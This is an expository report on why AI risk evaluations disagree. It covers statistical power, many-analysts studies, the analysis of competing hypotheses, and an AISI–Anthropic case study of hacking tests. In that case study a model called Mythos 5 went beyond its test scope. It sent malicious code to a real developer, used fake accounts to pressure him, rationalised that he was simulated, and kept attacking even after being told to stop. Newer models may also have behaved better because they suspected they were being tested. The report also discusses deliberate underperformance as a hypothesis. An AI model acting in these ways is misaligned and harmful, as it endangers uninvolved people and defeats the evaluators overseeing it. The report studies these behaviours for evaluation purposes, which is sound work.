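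Government institutes have run joint tests partly to learn how much such details matter. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran its first joint exercise in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to UK AISI, the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work to agree on good practice.

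A later exercise, led by Singapore, tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, tried them on two models in ten languages, and had both a language model and human annotators grade the replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the joint paper on the exercise, reports that the safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others and that the automated grader's reliability also varied. An institute that used only the automated grader would therefore have published different figures from one that used only human annotators, even for identical replies.

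The participants traced part of the problem to small procedural details. They recommended culturally appropriate translations, more thorough checks of the grader's prompt, and clearer instructions for annotators. Without clear instructions, if a model first refuses a request and then answers half of it, one annotator may record a refusal and another a safeguard failure. In a third exercise, on AI agents, the institutes focused more on methodological problems like these than on the models' scores.

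### Two trials with the same result

Even evaluators who use the same methods can seem to disagree if one of them has a larger sample. Imagine two trials of whether a model helps novices complete a task. In both, 20% of people succeed with the model and 10% succeed without it. The smaller trial has 50 people in each group, so ten succeed with the model and five without. The larger has 500 in each group, so 100 succeed with the model and 50 without.

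Both trials estimate the uplift at 10 percentage points, but with very different precision. The standard error of the difference, for groups of size *n*, is

√(0.2 × 0.8/*n* + 0.1 × 0.9/*n*) = √(0.25/*n*),

which is about 7.1 points for the smaller trial and 2.2 for the larger. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| People per group | Estimated uplift | 95% interval | Headline |
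|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 points | −4 to 24 points | "No significant uplift" |
| 500 | 10 points | 6 to 14 points | "Uplift" |

By convention, a result is statistically significant if its confidence interval excludes zero. Both headlines are correct by that convention, and they seem to contradict each other even though the estimates are identical. The smaller trial's interval includes both zero and an uplift of 20 points, which would be far more alarming than any value in the larger trial's interval.

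If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 10% to 20%, a trial with 50 people per group would have only about a three in ten chance of finding the uplift significant. Raising that chance to four in five would take roughly 200 people per group. Most small, honest trials would therefore report "no significant uplift" even though the model doubles a novice's chance of success. A developer and a critic who quote their confidence intervals will notice that they agree, but they probably won't if they quote only the headlines.

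### From a test score to a claim about the world

UK AISI writes that turning test results into risk assessments requires detailed models of how a capability would lead to harm. Forecasters who put numbers on biological risk also have to infer risk from test results.

Uplift studies require less extrapolation because they test people using a model instead of the model alone. In 2024, OpenAI and the research institute RAND each published an early study comparing people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant difference. Those studies were small and the models are long obsolete, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Two studies from 2026 are more informative, and they seem at first to conflict.

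In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. They registered their plan in advance and kept the investigators from knowing who was in which group. Participants attempted five tasks, and the main outcome was how many completed a core sequence of them.

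Hardly anyone did. The rate was 5.2% (four people) with language models and 6.6% (five people) without. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. By the arithmetic used above, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −2 to 29 points, similar to the interval in the smaller imaginary trial. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

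Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much more striking difference in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both groups worked at a computer on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers had scores from experts using only the internet for four of the sets, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three. Nearly 90% of participants said safeguards had given them little trouble.

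The two studies measured different things, so a newspaper could fairly report from one that AI barely helps novices in the laboratory, and from the other, which used problems on a computer, that it makes them better than experts. Computer problems test whether people can find and apply knowledge. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, so someone who understands every step of a procedure may still contaminate a sample.

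The laboratory trial was large enough to show that the larger effect did not fully carry over. It had a better than 90% chance of detecting a fourfold improvement, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 26%, but it would probably have missed a doubling. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices in the laboratory, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

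The laboratory trial is also evidence about people who used mid-2025 models for one summer. Zhang and colleagues found that language models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, which suggests that the novices were not using the models to their full potential. People may learn to use them better, and the models have improved a great deal since. A developer could cite the trial to argue that mid-2025 models added little practical risk, but would need new evidence for a model released in late 2026.

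### Identical data, different results

Sharing the raw data removes many of these causes but does not guarantee agreement, as two large experiments on scientists have shown. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine did not.

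The teams had to decide, for instance, whether to adjust for a player's position or league, and between them they used 21 different combinations of such adjustments. Their estimates of darker-skinned players' odds of a red card, compared with lighter-skinned players', ranged from 11% lower to almost three times as high, with a median of 31% higher. The estimates varied this much even though the teams had commented on one another's methods before finishing. None of the obvious measures of the teams (their expertise, their initial beliefs, or the quality ratings other teams gave their analyses) explained the spread well, so it would have been hard to find the right answer by picking the best analysts.

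In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave seventy teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. The teams tested nine hypotheses about which brain regions would respond, and no two teams processed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, and for three others only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so a reader who saw only one team's paper might easily have come away with the minority view.

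Many teams produced similar maps of brain activity but disagreed about whether a region had passed the threshold for significance. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps, they found substantial agreement about which regions were active. Turning estimates into yes-or-no answers had exaggerated the disagreement, much as it did when METR and Anthropic differed over a factor of two. The researchers also ran markets in which scientists bet on how many teams would report each finding. The bettors, including those who had analysed the data themselves, expected far more positive results than the teams reported.

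Neither experiment involved AI, and an analyst has fewer decisions to make about a simple test score than about a brain scan. But transcripts of an AI agent require many decisions, because they can run to thousands of steps and the reader has to judge what the model was trying to do and why.

### Two readings of the same transcripts

In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of transcripts from AISI's July hacking tests. The tests asked models to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left the models connected to the internet. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI tested seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

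In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve its challenge by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press the developer to approve the code. This is a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach a target through software the target might use. The developer never approved the code, and AISI found no real harm.

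Even the size of the incident depends on whether one counts actions or runs, and on which models one includes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the 19 actions. Anthropic reported 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. Across all the models, the figure is 10 of 122 runs, or 8%.

A few researchers at Anthropic and a few at AISI could read the unredacted transcripts, and the two groups discussed their findings as they worked. Each organisation also had a stake in the explanation, because Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had designed the test, including its faulty instructions.

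AISI focused on whether Mythos 5 had really believed its victim was part of the exercise. The model had called the people it attacked "personas", and in August AISI was still unsure how far it had believed the scenario was fictional. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulated internet to replay the moment before the attack. During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers edited this summary, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was real and outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

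After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The wording of a question affected how general the problem looked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether a real person would be harmed, six of the seven models they compared often answered yes and attacked anyway. Only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the question was whether the developer was real.

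The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the idea that the developer was simulated. They knew the developer was real, so they may have noticed bad arguments for the false answer more readily, which slightly weakens this evidence. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which makes a lack of ability an unlikely explanation.

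Anthropic had already found a similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning in separate incidents, as Järviniemi and colleagues note. The bias was more excusable in those cases because, as Anthropic acknowledged, its set-up described the environment as a simulation without internet access when the model was in fact online. On the AISI case, XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared and newer models much better behaved. They differ over why the newer models improved. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they knew they were being tested.

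AISI's evidence on this comes mostly from a larger experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also looked at the reasons models gave when they stopped short of trying.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
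|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

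GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often in longer runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% score may be weak evidence of how it would act on the real internet.

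The two organisations disagree about why the score fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models considered this far more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. That could explain the fall, but better training would produce the same result.

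Neither side has claimed certainty, and both could be right in part. The July transcripts can't settle this dispute over inference, because they show how Mythos 5 behaved, not how its successors would behave unobserved. Comparing only the runs in which a newer model voiced no suspicion would help a little, but those runs may be unusual in other ways, and a model can suspect something without writing it down. A better test would use simulations realistic enough that the newer models rarely suspect anything, and AISI is working to make its simulations more realistic. If the newer models still refrained from attacking, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger. If they attacked about as often as Mythos 5, their low scores would have been largely a product of the test.

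Until then, AISI's caution seems the safer guide for anyone deciding how far to trust the newer models with unsupervised work, because an undeserved good score is more dangerous than an undeserved bad one. AISI has also arranged for METR, which neither trained the model nor ran the test, to review the incident independently with access to the transcripts.

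## Do structured analytic techniques make judgments more accurate?

The same evidence fitted more than one explanation of why newer models behaved better, so UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed about the cause. Intelligence analysts often face this problem, and their agencies train them in structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. The best-known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). In experiments, ACH has improved accuracy little or not at all, though it seems to help people notice which evidence matters.

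### How the techniques spread

Richards Heuer developed ACH at the CIA because he was worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. At first, analysts could choose whether to use such techniques. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 exposed serious intelligence failures, the US Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring the techniques, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, write that agencies adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible, and made little effort to test them.

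In a key assumptions check, one of the simpler techniques, analysts write down the assumptions their conclusion depends on and question each one. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), a RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a CIA paper built around such a check. The analysts found four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each, they set out the evidence on both sides, noted what they didn't know, and considered what would follow if the assumption was wrong or no longer true. A developer that calls a model safe because it failed a hacking test could do the same. One of its assumptions is that attackers will have no better tools than the testers had.

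A list of indicators is a set of observable events that analysts choose in advance and check periodically to see how a situation is changing. For example, a team that expects a model to stay below a capability threshold could write down which scores in the next evaluation would prove the team wrong. Other techniques involve assigning someone to argue the opposite case or setting up rival teams.

### ACH on a low test score

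Suppose a model scores low on a dangerous task. When the testers give it better tools, its score jumps. There are three hypotheses about the low score: the model lacks the ability, the testers elicited it poorly, or it underperformed on purpose. In the version of ACH that Mandel and colleagues tested, an analyst would take eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
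3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate every cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column, ignoring the positive ones. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
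7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name indicators to watch for in future.

The matrix might look like this.

| Evidence | Lacks the ability | Poorly elicited | Underperforms on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low first score | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Jump with better tools | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The low score fits all three hypotheses, so the analyst removes it in step 4. The jump is hard to explain if the model lacks the ability. It is also somewhat surprising if the model was underperforming on purpose, because such a model would probably have kept underperforming with the new tools. Under ACH, the analyst therefore ranks poor elicitation first, deliberate underperformance second and lack of ability last.

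The standard mathematical method for this problem is Bayes' rule. The analyst starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the chance of seeing each piece of evidence if that hypothesis were true (the likelihood), and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The calculation below assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Likelihood of low score | Likelihood of jump | Product | Final probability |
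|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the ability | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.054 | 22% |
| Poorly elicited | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.168 | 68% |
| Underperforms on purpose | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.024 | 10% |

Both methods rank poor elicitation first, but they differ on the other two hypotheses. Bayes' rule makes lack of ability about twice as probable as deliberate underperformance, because it started out six times as probable. ACH has no step for starting probabilities. If these had been 90% for lack of ability, 8% for poor elicitation and 2% for deliberate underperformance, Bayes' rule would have given about 62%, 34% and 4%, making lack of ability the most probable, but the ACH totals would not have changed.

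ACH does make the analyst compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis, including the unwelcome ones. The first row of the matrix shows that the low score barely helps to choose between the hypotheses, although a team convinced that its model is harmless might take it as confirmation. By Bayes' rule, the score alone raises the probability that the model lacks the ability only from 60% to 63%.

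### What the total leaves out

ACH can discard strong evidence because it ignores positive ratings. Suppose somebody finds a transcript in which the model reasons about hiding its ability. Say the chance of finding one is 30% if the model underperforms on purpose and 1% under each of the other two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of deliberate underperformance from 10% to 77%. But if an analyst rates the transcript as highly consistent with that hypothesis and neutral for the other two, all three inconsistency totals stay the same.

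A different analyst might rate the transcript as highly inconsistent with the other two hypotheses. The totals would then be −4, −2 and −1, and deliberate underperformance would come first. ACH doesn't clearly define "consistent", so both ratings are defensible. Mandel and colleagues point out that the word could refer to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, how probable the evidence makes the hypothesis, or just a feeling that the two go together. A British defence handbook tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, but the American guide is vaguer.

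Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule against counting support comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but most intelligence questions concern particular situations, where a single observation rarely rules anything out. In the example, a model that lacks the ability still has a one in ten chance of showing the jump.

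ACH also gives no guidance on overlapping evidence. If the testers repeat the improved set-up on an almost identical task and see the same jump, they learn very little, but adding a row to the matrix for the second result would double the total against lack of ability. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) cite an experiment they ran with Irwin. ACH users in that experiment tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate evidence, and making the overlap more obvious made this worse.

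### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

The early evidence was mixed. Artner and colleagues cite a study published by a US military college in 2000, in which structured hypothesis testing made analysts much more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004; the 2008 journal version lists Lehner first) used a messier problem. It asked 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, what caused the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The possible causes were powder bags rammed in too hard, a spark from friction, and a device that a gun captain had planted. Half the participants learned ACH and filled in a matrix as they read the evidence. The others just read the evidence and filled in a matrix at the end.

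The 60 pieces of evidence came in four rounds. The first two favoured ramming and the planted device, and the last two undermined both, leaving friction as the best-supported hypothesis in the researchers' opinion. Participants generally recognised when evidence contradicted their current belief, but gave that evidence less weight than evidence that confirmed the belief. ACH reduced this bias only in participants without analyst experience. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, attribute this partly to the experienced participants having shown less bias to begin with.

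With only about six people in each combination of experience and method, the result could easily be due to chance. The experiment also could not measure accuracy, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion.

Later experiments were less favourable to ACH. Whitesmith (2019) gave an intelligence scenario to 46 people, seven of them from British intelligence and the rest university staff and students. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which the evidence arrived. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) asked 191 law students to investigate a suspect. Whether or not they had learned ACH, the students chose more questions that might point to innocence than to guilt, so there was little confirmation bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of those trained in ACH said they had used the matrix.

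Professional analysts may not need much protection from confirmation bias. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems designed to reveal how they weighed evidence. About 66% balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis. Another 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) prescribes.

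The researchers then changed how credible some of the evidence was. Almost all of those who balanced the evidence (98%) changed their answer appropriately, compared with only a third of the nine people who relied on contrary evidence. That group is too small for the exact figure to mean much, but the result doesn't support ACH's rule of relying on contrary evidence.

In a separate experiment with 161 university students and staff, the same team tested the layout of the matrix. When hypotheses were in rows and evidence in columns, most people chose the answer that took contrary evidence into account. With the rows and columns swapped to match ACH, or with plain text, most chose the answer favoured by supporting evidence alone. Neither 2024 experiment tested the whole ACH procedure, but if this result holds up, putting hypotheses in rows would be an easy improvement.

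### Fifty analysts and four tribes

To measure accuracy, researchers need a problem with a known answer. Mandel and colleagues invented one about a captive who belonged to one of four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of a region's population. Participants learned twelve facts about the captive and how common each was in every tribe. For example, the captive was under 40, as were 90% of people in two of the tribes and 10% in the others. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, respectively.

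The participants were 50 British intelligence analysts, mostly fairly new to the job. The researchers randomly chose half to take their organisation's half-day ACH course first and to use the technique on the problem. The others worked however they liked.

Neither group did well. The average gap between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without, while random numbers would have scored 0.33. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that ACH made analysts less accurate. But the 95% interval for ACH's effect ranged from a 0.02 decrease in error to a 0.11 increase, so any benefit on this task was probably small.

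The captive belonged to exactly one of the four tribes, so each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100%, but many analysts' did not. The average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without, though this difference was not statistically significant either. The two groups also ranked the tribes about equally poorly, so ACH showed no clear benefit even if it is only meant to put hypotheses in order.

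ACH did help analysts judge how useful each fact was. Analysts rated the usefulness of twelve facts, and the researchers compared these ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the other group, where 1 would be a perfect match. Yet ACH users who judged usefulness well were hardly more accurate than those who judged it badly. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that the matrix draws analysts' attention to the value of each fact but gives them a crude rule for combining the facts.

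Dhami and colleagues (2019) reviewed the written work of the same 50 analysts. Some totals for the untrained group are lower because some of its analysts didn't write down enough to judge.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were most telling | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether other assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
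| Gave two or more tribes the same rank | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Picked the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH changed how analysts worked, sometimes for the better, but did not make them noticeably more likely to pick the right tribe. Converting percentages into only five ratings naturally produced many ties. The neglect of population shares is more serious, because ACH has no step for these starting probabilities.

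Most of the ACH group did not follow the technique. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on contrary evidence, and 19 also counted supporting evidence. Of the untrained analysts, 14 drew an ACH-style matrix without being told to. The experiment therefore compared ACH as people use it after a short course with methods that were sometimes quite similar. A defender could fairly say that it did not test ACH done properly, but the rule most analysts broke, against counting supporting evidence, is the hardest part of the technique to justify.

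### Vaguer evidence

Participants in the earlier experiment got exact percentages, which real analysts rarely get, and the captive had taken a truth serum. Karvetski and Mandel therefore tested ACH on less certain evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check in which one answer was rated "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with ratings such as "fairly reliable". Participants first said what probability each term meant to them.

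These cases had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether people's judgments were consistent with one another and with their own interpretation of the terms. ACH did not help on any measure. In both groups, people adjusted their views much less than Bayes' rule required, and the probabilities they gave the two possibilities added up to more than 100%.

The study included pairs of cases that were identical except that the two labels were swapped, and participants were not told about the pairs. Someone who reasoned consistently would have given matching answers. The average mismatch was 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without, a small difference on the border of statistical significance. ACH users also tended to give weight to worthless evidence. A claim they considered as likely to be false as true still had about a third of the effect of one they considered certain.

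### Rescaling and averaging

Mandel and colleagues also tried correcting the tribe judgments after the analysts had finished. First they adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, changing them as little as possible. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each loses five percentage points. Then they averaged the adjusted probabilities across analysts.

The first step cut the average error by 35%, and the two steps together cut it by 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the judgments of just two or three people. The last two rows of the table follow from the study's correct answers but are not in the study itself.

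| Source of the probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 0.26 |
| Analysts not using ACH | 0.21 |
| All 50 analysts, adjusted to add up to 100% | 0.15 |
| All 50 analysts, adjusted and then averaged | 0.09 |
| Saying 25% for every tribe | 0.13 |
| Repeating the tribes' population shares | 0.10 |

These corrections clearly did more than ACH to reduce error, but the table also shows why they may help less on other problems. None of the correct probabilities was extreme, so anything that pulled extreme answers towards the middle reduced the error. An analyst who ignored the facts about the captive and just gave the population shares would have done almost as well as all 50 analysts combined.

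Mandel and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that averaging reduced the error of random numbers about as much as it reduced the analysts' error. The analysts' ranking of the tribes is better evidence that they knew something. Averaging more analysts made the ranking more accurate, which did not happen with random numbers.

In an experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin asked people for probabilities before and after they used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Averages of the judgments made before ACH were more accurate than averages of those made after, and the gap grew with the number of people averaged. A team that plans to combine several assessors' estimates could therefore lose accuracy by having each assessor use ACH first.

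### Opposite biases and random error

Chang, Tetlock and their co-authors have argued since 2016 that designers of structured techniques overlook two problems. One is that a technique meant to correct a bias may push people too far the other way. Many techniques try to make analysts less sure of themselves, but when Mandel and Barnes studied real intelligence forecasts in 2014, they found that the analysts were already underconfident. They could remove much of the error by making the forecasts more extreme, whereas a technique against overconfidence would make them less extreme.

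The same could happen in AI assessment. Evaluators who worry that a low score is misleading might learn to look for evidence that the model has the ability being tested. If they already underestimated the chance that it lacks the ability, this training would make their judgments less accurate. Choosing the right correction requires measuring which way the evaluators are biased.

The second problem is random error, which Chang and colleagues call "noise neglect". Every extra rating is another chance for two people, or one person on two days, to rate the same thing differently. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts look at the same five pieces of evidence. They agree that all five count weakly against hypothesis A, and that three of the five count rather more strongly against B. They differ only in how readily they give a −2. All three give A a total of −5, but their totals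 for B are −6, −5 and −3, so the first analyst favours A, the second has a tie and the third favours B. The mismatched answers in the graffiti cases are consistent with this criticism, but the effect there was small.

### Reviews and a more flexible technique

Reviewers have reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things. For the RAND review, Artner and colleagues examined 63 intelligence reports from 2013 and 2014. A structured technique had a clear role in about a quarter of them. Those reports covered a wider range of possible outcomes, while the others mostly assumed that current trends would continue.

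This is weak evidence that the techniques improved anything. Half of the reports that used a technique contained alternative scenarios, and a report built around several scenarios can be expected to discuss several outcomes. The analysts or their managers also decided when to use a technique, so the reports that used one may have differed from the rest in other ways. Artner and colleagues did not check whether any forecasts came true, and described their study as a pilot for larger ones. None of the agencies they asked routinely measured what the techniques achieved.

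Coulthart's doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, was more positive. It reviewed research on twelve techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. But it also suggested that weighing evidence matters more than looking for contrary evidence, which counts against the way ACH adds up its ratings. A small experiment with 21 students supported the same conclusion.

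Mandel and colleagues reject the favourable verdict on ACH, which Coulthart repeated in a 2017 article. They argue that the earlier studies were too small, often lacked a proper comparison group, and hardly ever measured accuracy. They seem to be right, and most of the larger experiments came later. Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, counted six experiments on ACH and concluded that it has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might be useful. They advise agencies not to require it. Mandel helped run three of the six experiments, so he was partly reviewing his own work, but the other three, by separate teams, did not find a clear benefit for professionals either.

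A looser structure may work better. *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) compared how well American graduates recruited online reasoned about an intelligence problem without help, with a technique that had a fixed order of steps, and with a more flexible technique called TRACE. They reasoned best with TRACE.

This test measured how well people reasoned, which may not match how often they were right. It also does not show that TRACE is better than ACH, because, as Wilcox and Mandel point out, the fixed technique had no matrix and let people count supporting evidence. Still, the result is a reason to try prompts that assessors can use in any order before requiring them to follow a long procedure. Assessors might also be more willing to use such prompts, since one in three of the 80 analysts Coulthart surveyed said they never used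 structured techniques.

### Can other people follow the reasoning?

Defenders of the techniques say they were always meant to do more than improve accuracy. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends ACH for controversial issues, when analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgment. Artner and colleagues similarly argue that readers who can see an analyst's assumptions can substitute their own. Heuer later argued that accuracy is a poor test because an unlikely event can still follow a good probability estimate.

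That last argument does not apply to the tribe problem, where researchers compared analysts' probabilities with calculated ones. But the point about audit trails matters for AI assessment, because an outside reviewer who can follow a developer's reasoning is more likely to find mistakes in it. A technique that didn't make the developer more accurate could still be worth using if it helped the reviewer.

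Researchers have tested this only indirectly, and the results are not encouraging. In the tribe experiment, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached conclusions that did not match their own final matrices. A reviewer who relied on the matrices would have misunderstood how those nine had decided. Only one of the 25 applied the ratings consistently from one fact to the next. Artner and colleagues found that most of the reports with alternative scenarios didn't explain where those scenarios came from.

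Adding more structure to the argument may help. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 20 students in which some used a version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that also asked for their premises and posed critical questions. These students stated their assumptions more explicitly than those who used ordinary ACH, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. The study had no group working without ACH, so it can't show whether either version is better than an ordinary written explanation.

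Heuer also thought a matrix could help people who disagree find exactly where they differ. This is probably the most promising use of ACH for rival AI assessments. Suppose two assessors of the model with the low score agree on everything except how likely the jump was if the model was underperforming on purpose. One says 30% and the other 90%, perhaps because the second thinks the model didn't recognise the later test as a test. By Bayes' rule, the first assessor puts deliberate underperformance at 10% and the second at 24%. They now know to check whether the model recognised the later test, instead of arguing about the low score.

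To do this, they need to write probabilities in the cells, because ratings from −2 to +2 would hide how much the disagreement matters. They don't need ACH's totals.

There is little evidence on whether groups do better with a matrix. In an experiment that Dhami and colleagues summarise, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in all nine groups and was stronger in those whose members began with similar beliefs. The experiment had no groups working without ACH for comparison. For AI risk reports, the test that would matter most is to give a finished matrix to an independent reviewer and count the errors the reviewer finds. None of the experiments described here did this.

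### From laboratory problems to AI models

The tribe and graffiti problems came with a complete list of hypotheses, only one of which could be true, but explanations of a model's behaviour often overlap. A model could be poorly elicited and also hold back on purpose, so the three columns in the example would need a fourth for the combination. The right explanation may be one nobody has thought of, such as a fault in the scoring software, and no method of weighing the listed hypotheses can make up for leaving it out.

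Participants in these experiments mostly worked alone for a few hours on unfamiliar subjects, whereas AI evaluators may spend weeks on a model they know well. Mandel and colleagues see no reason why ACH should help with murky real problems when it doesn't help with tidy ones. That is reasonable, but a list of hypotheses may be more useful when people would otherwise forget some of them. In the tribe experiment, participants didn't have to come up with the four tribes themselves, and nearly everyone in both groups listed all four.

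Deception makes the comparison even harder. Analysts could take every fact about the captive at face value because of the truth serum, but an evaluator who suspects deliberate underperformance has to consider whether the model is producing the evidence to mislead. If so, two low scores and a plausible excuse in the transcript would all have the same cause, and counting them separately would repeat ACH users' mistake of counting overlapping evidence more than once.

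AI evaluators can often run another test, which is a big advantage over most intelligence analysts. They can repeat the dangerous task with different tools, or train the model on it and see whether the score rises faster than expected for a model learning something new. Before running a test, they can write down how likely each result would be under each hypothesis. If those probabilities barely differ between hypotheses, the test isn't worth running.

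## Does appointing a critic or a rival team uncover errors?

A structured technique usually leaves analysts to question their own reasoning. An organisation can instead bring in other people's reasoning in four common ways. A devil's advocate is a member of the group who argues against the favoured view, whether or not they believe it is wrong. A rival team gets the same evidence as the first team and writes its own assessment. A red team tries to make a system fail. A recorded dissent is an objection from someone who actually disagrees, printed alongside the majority's view.

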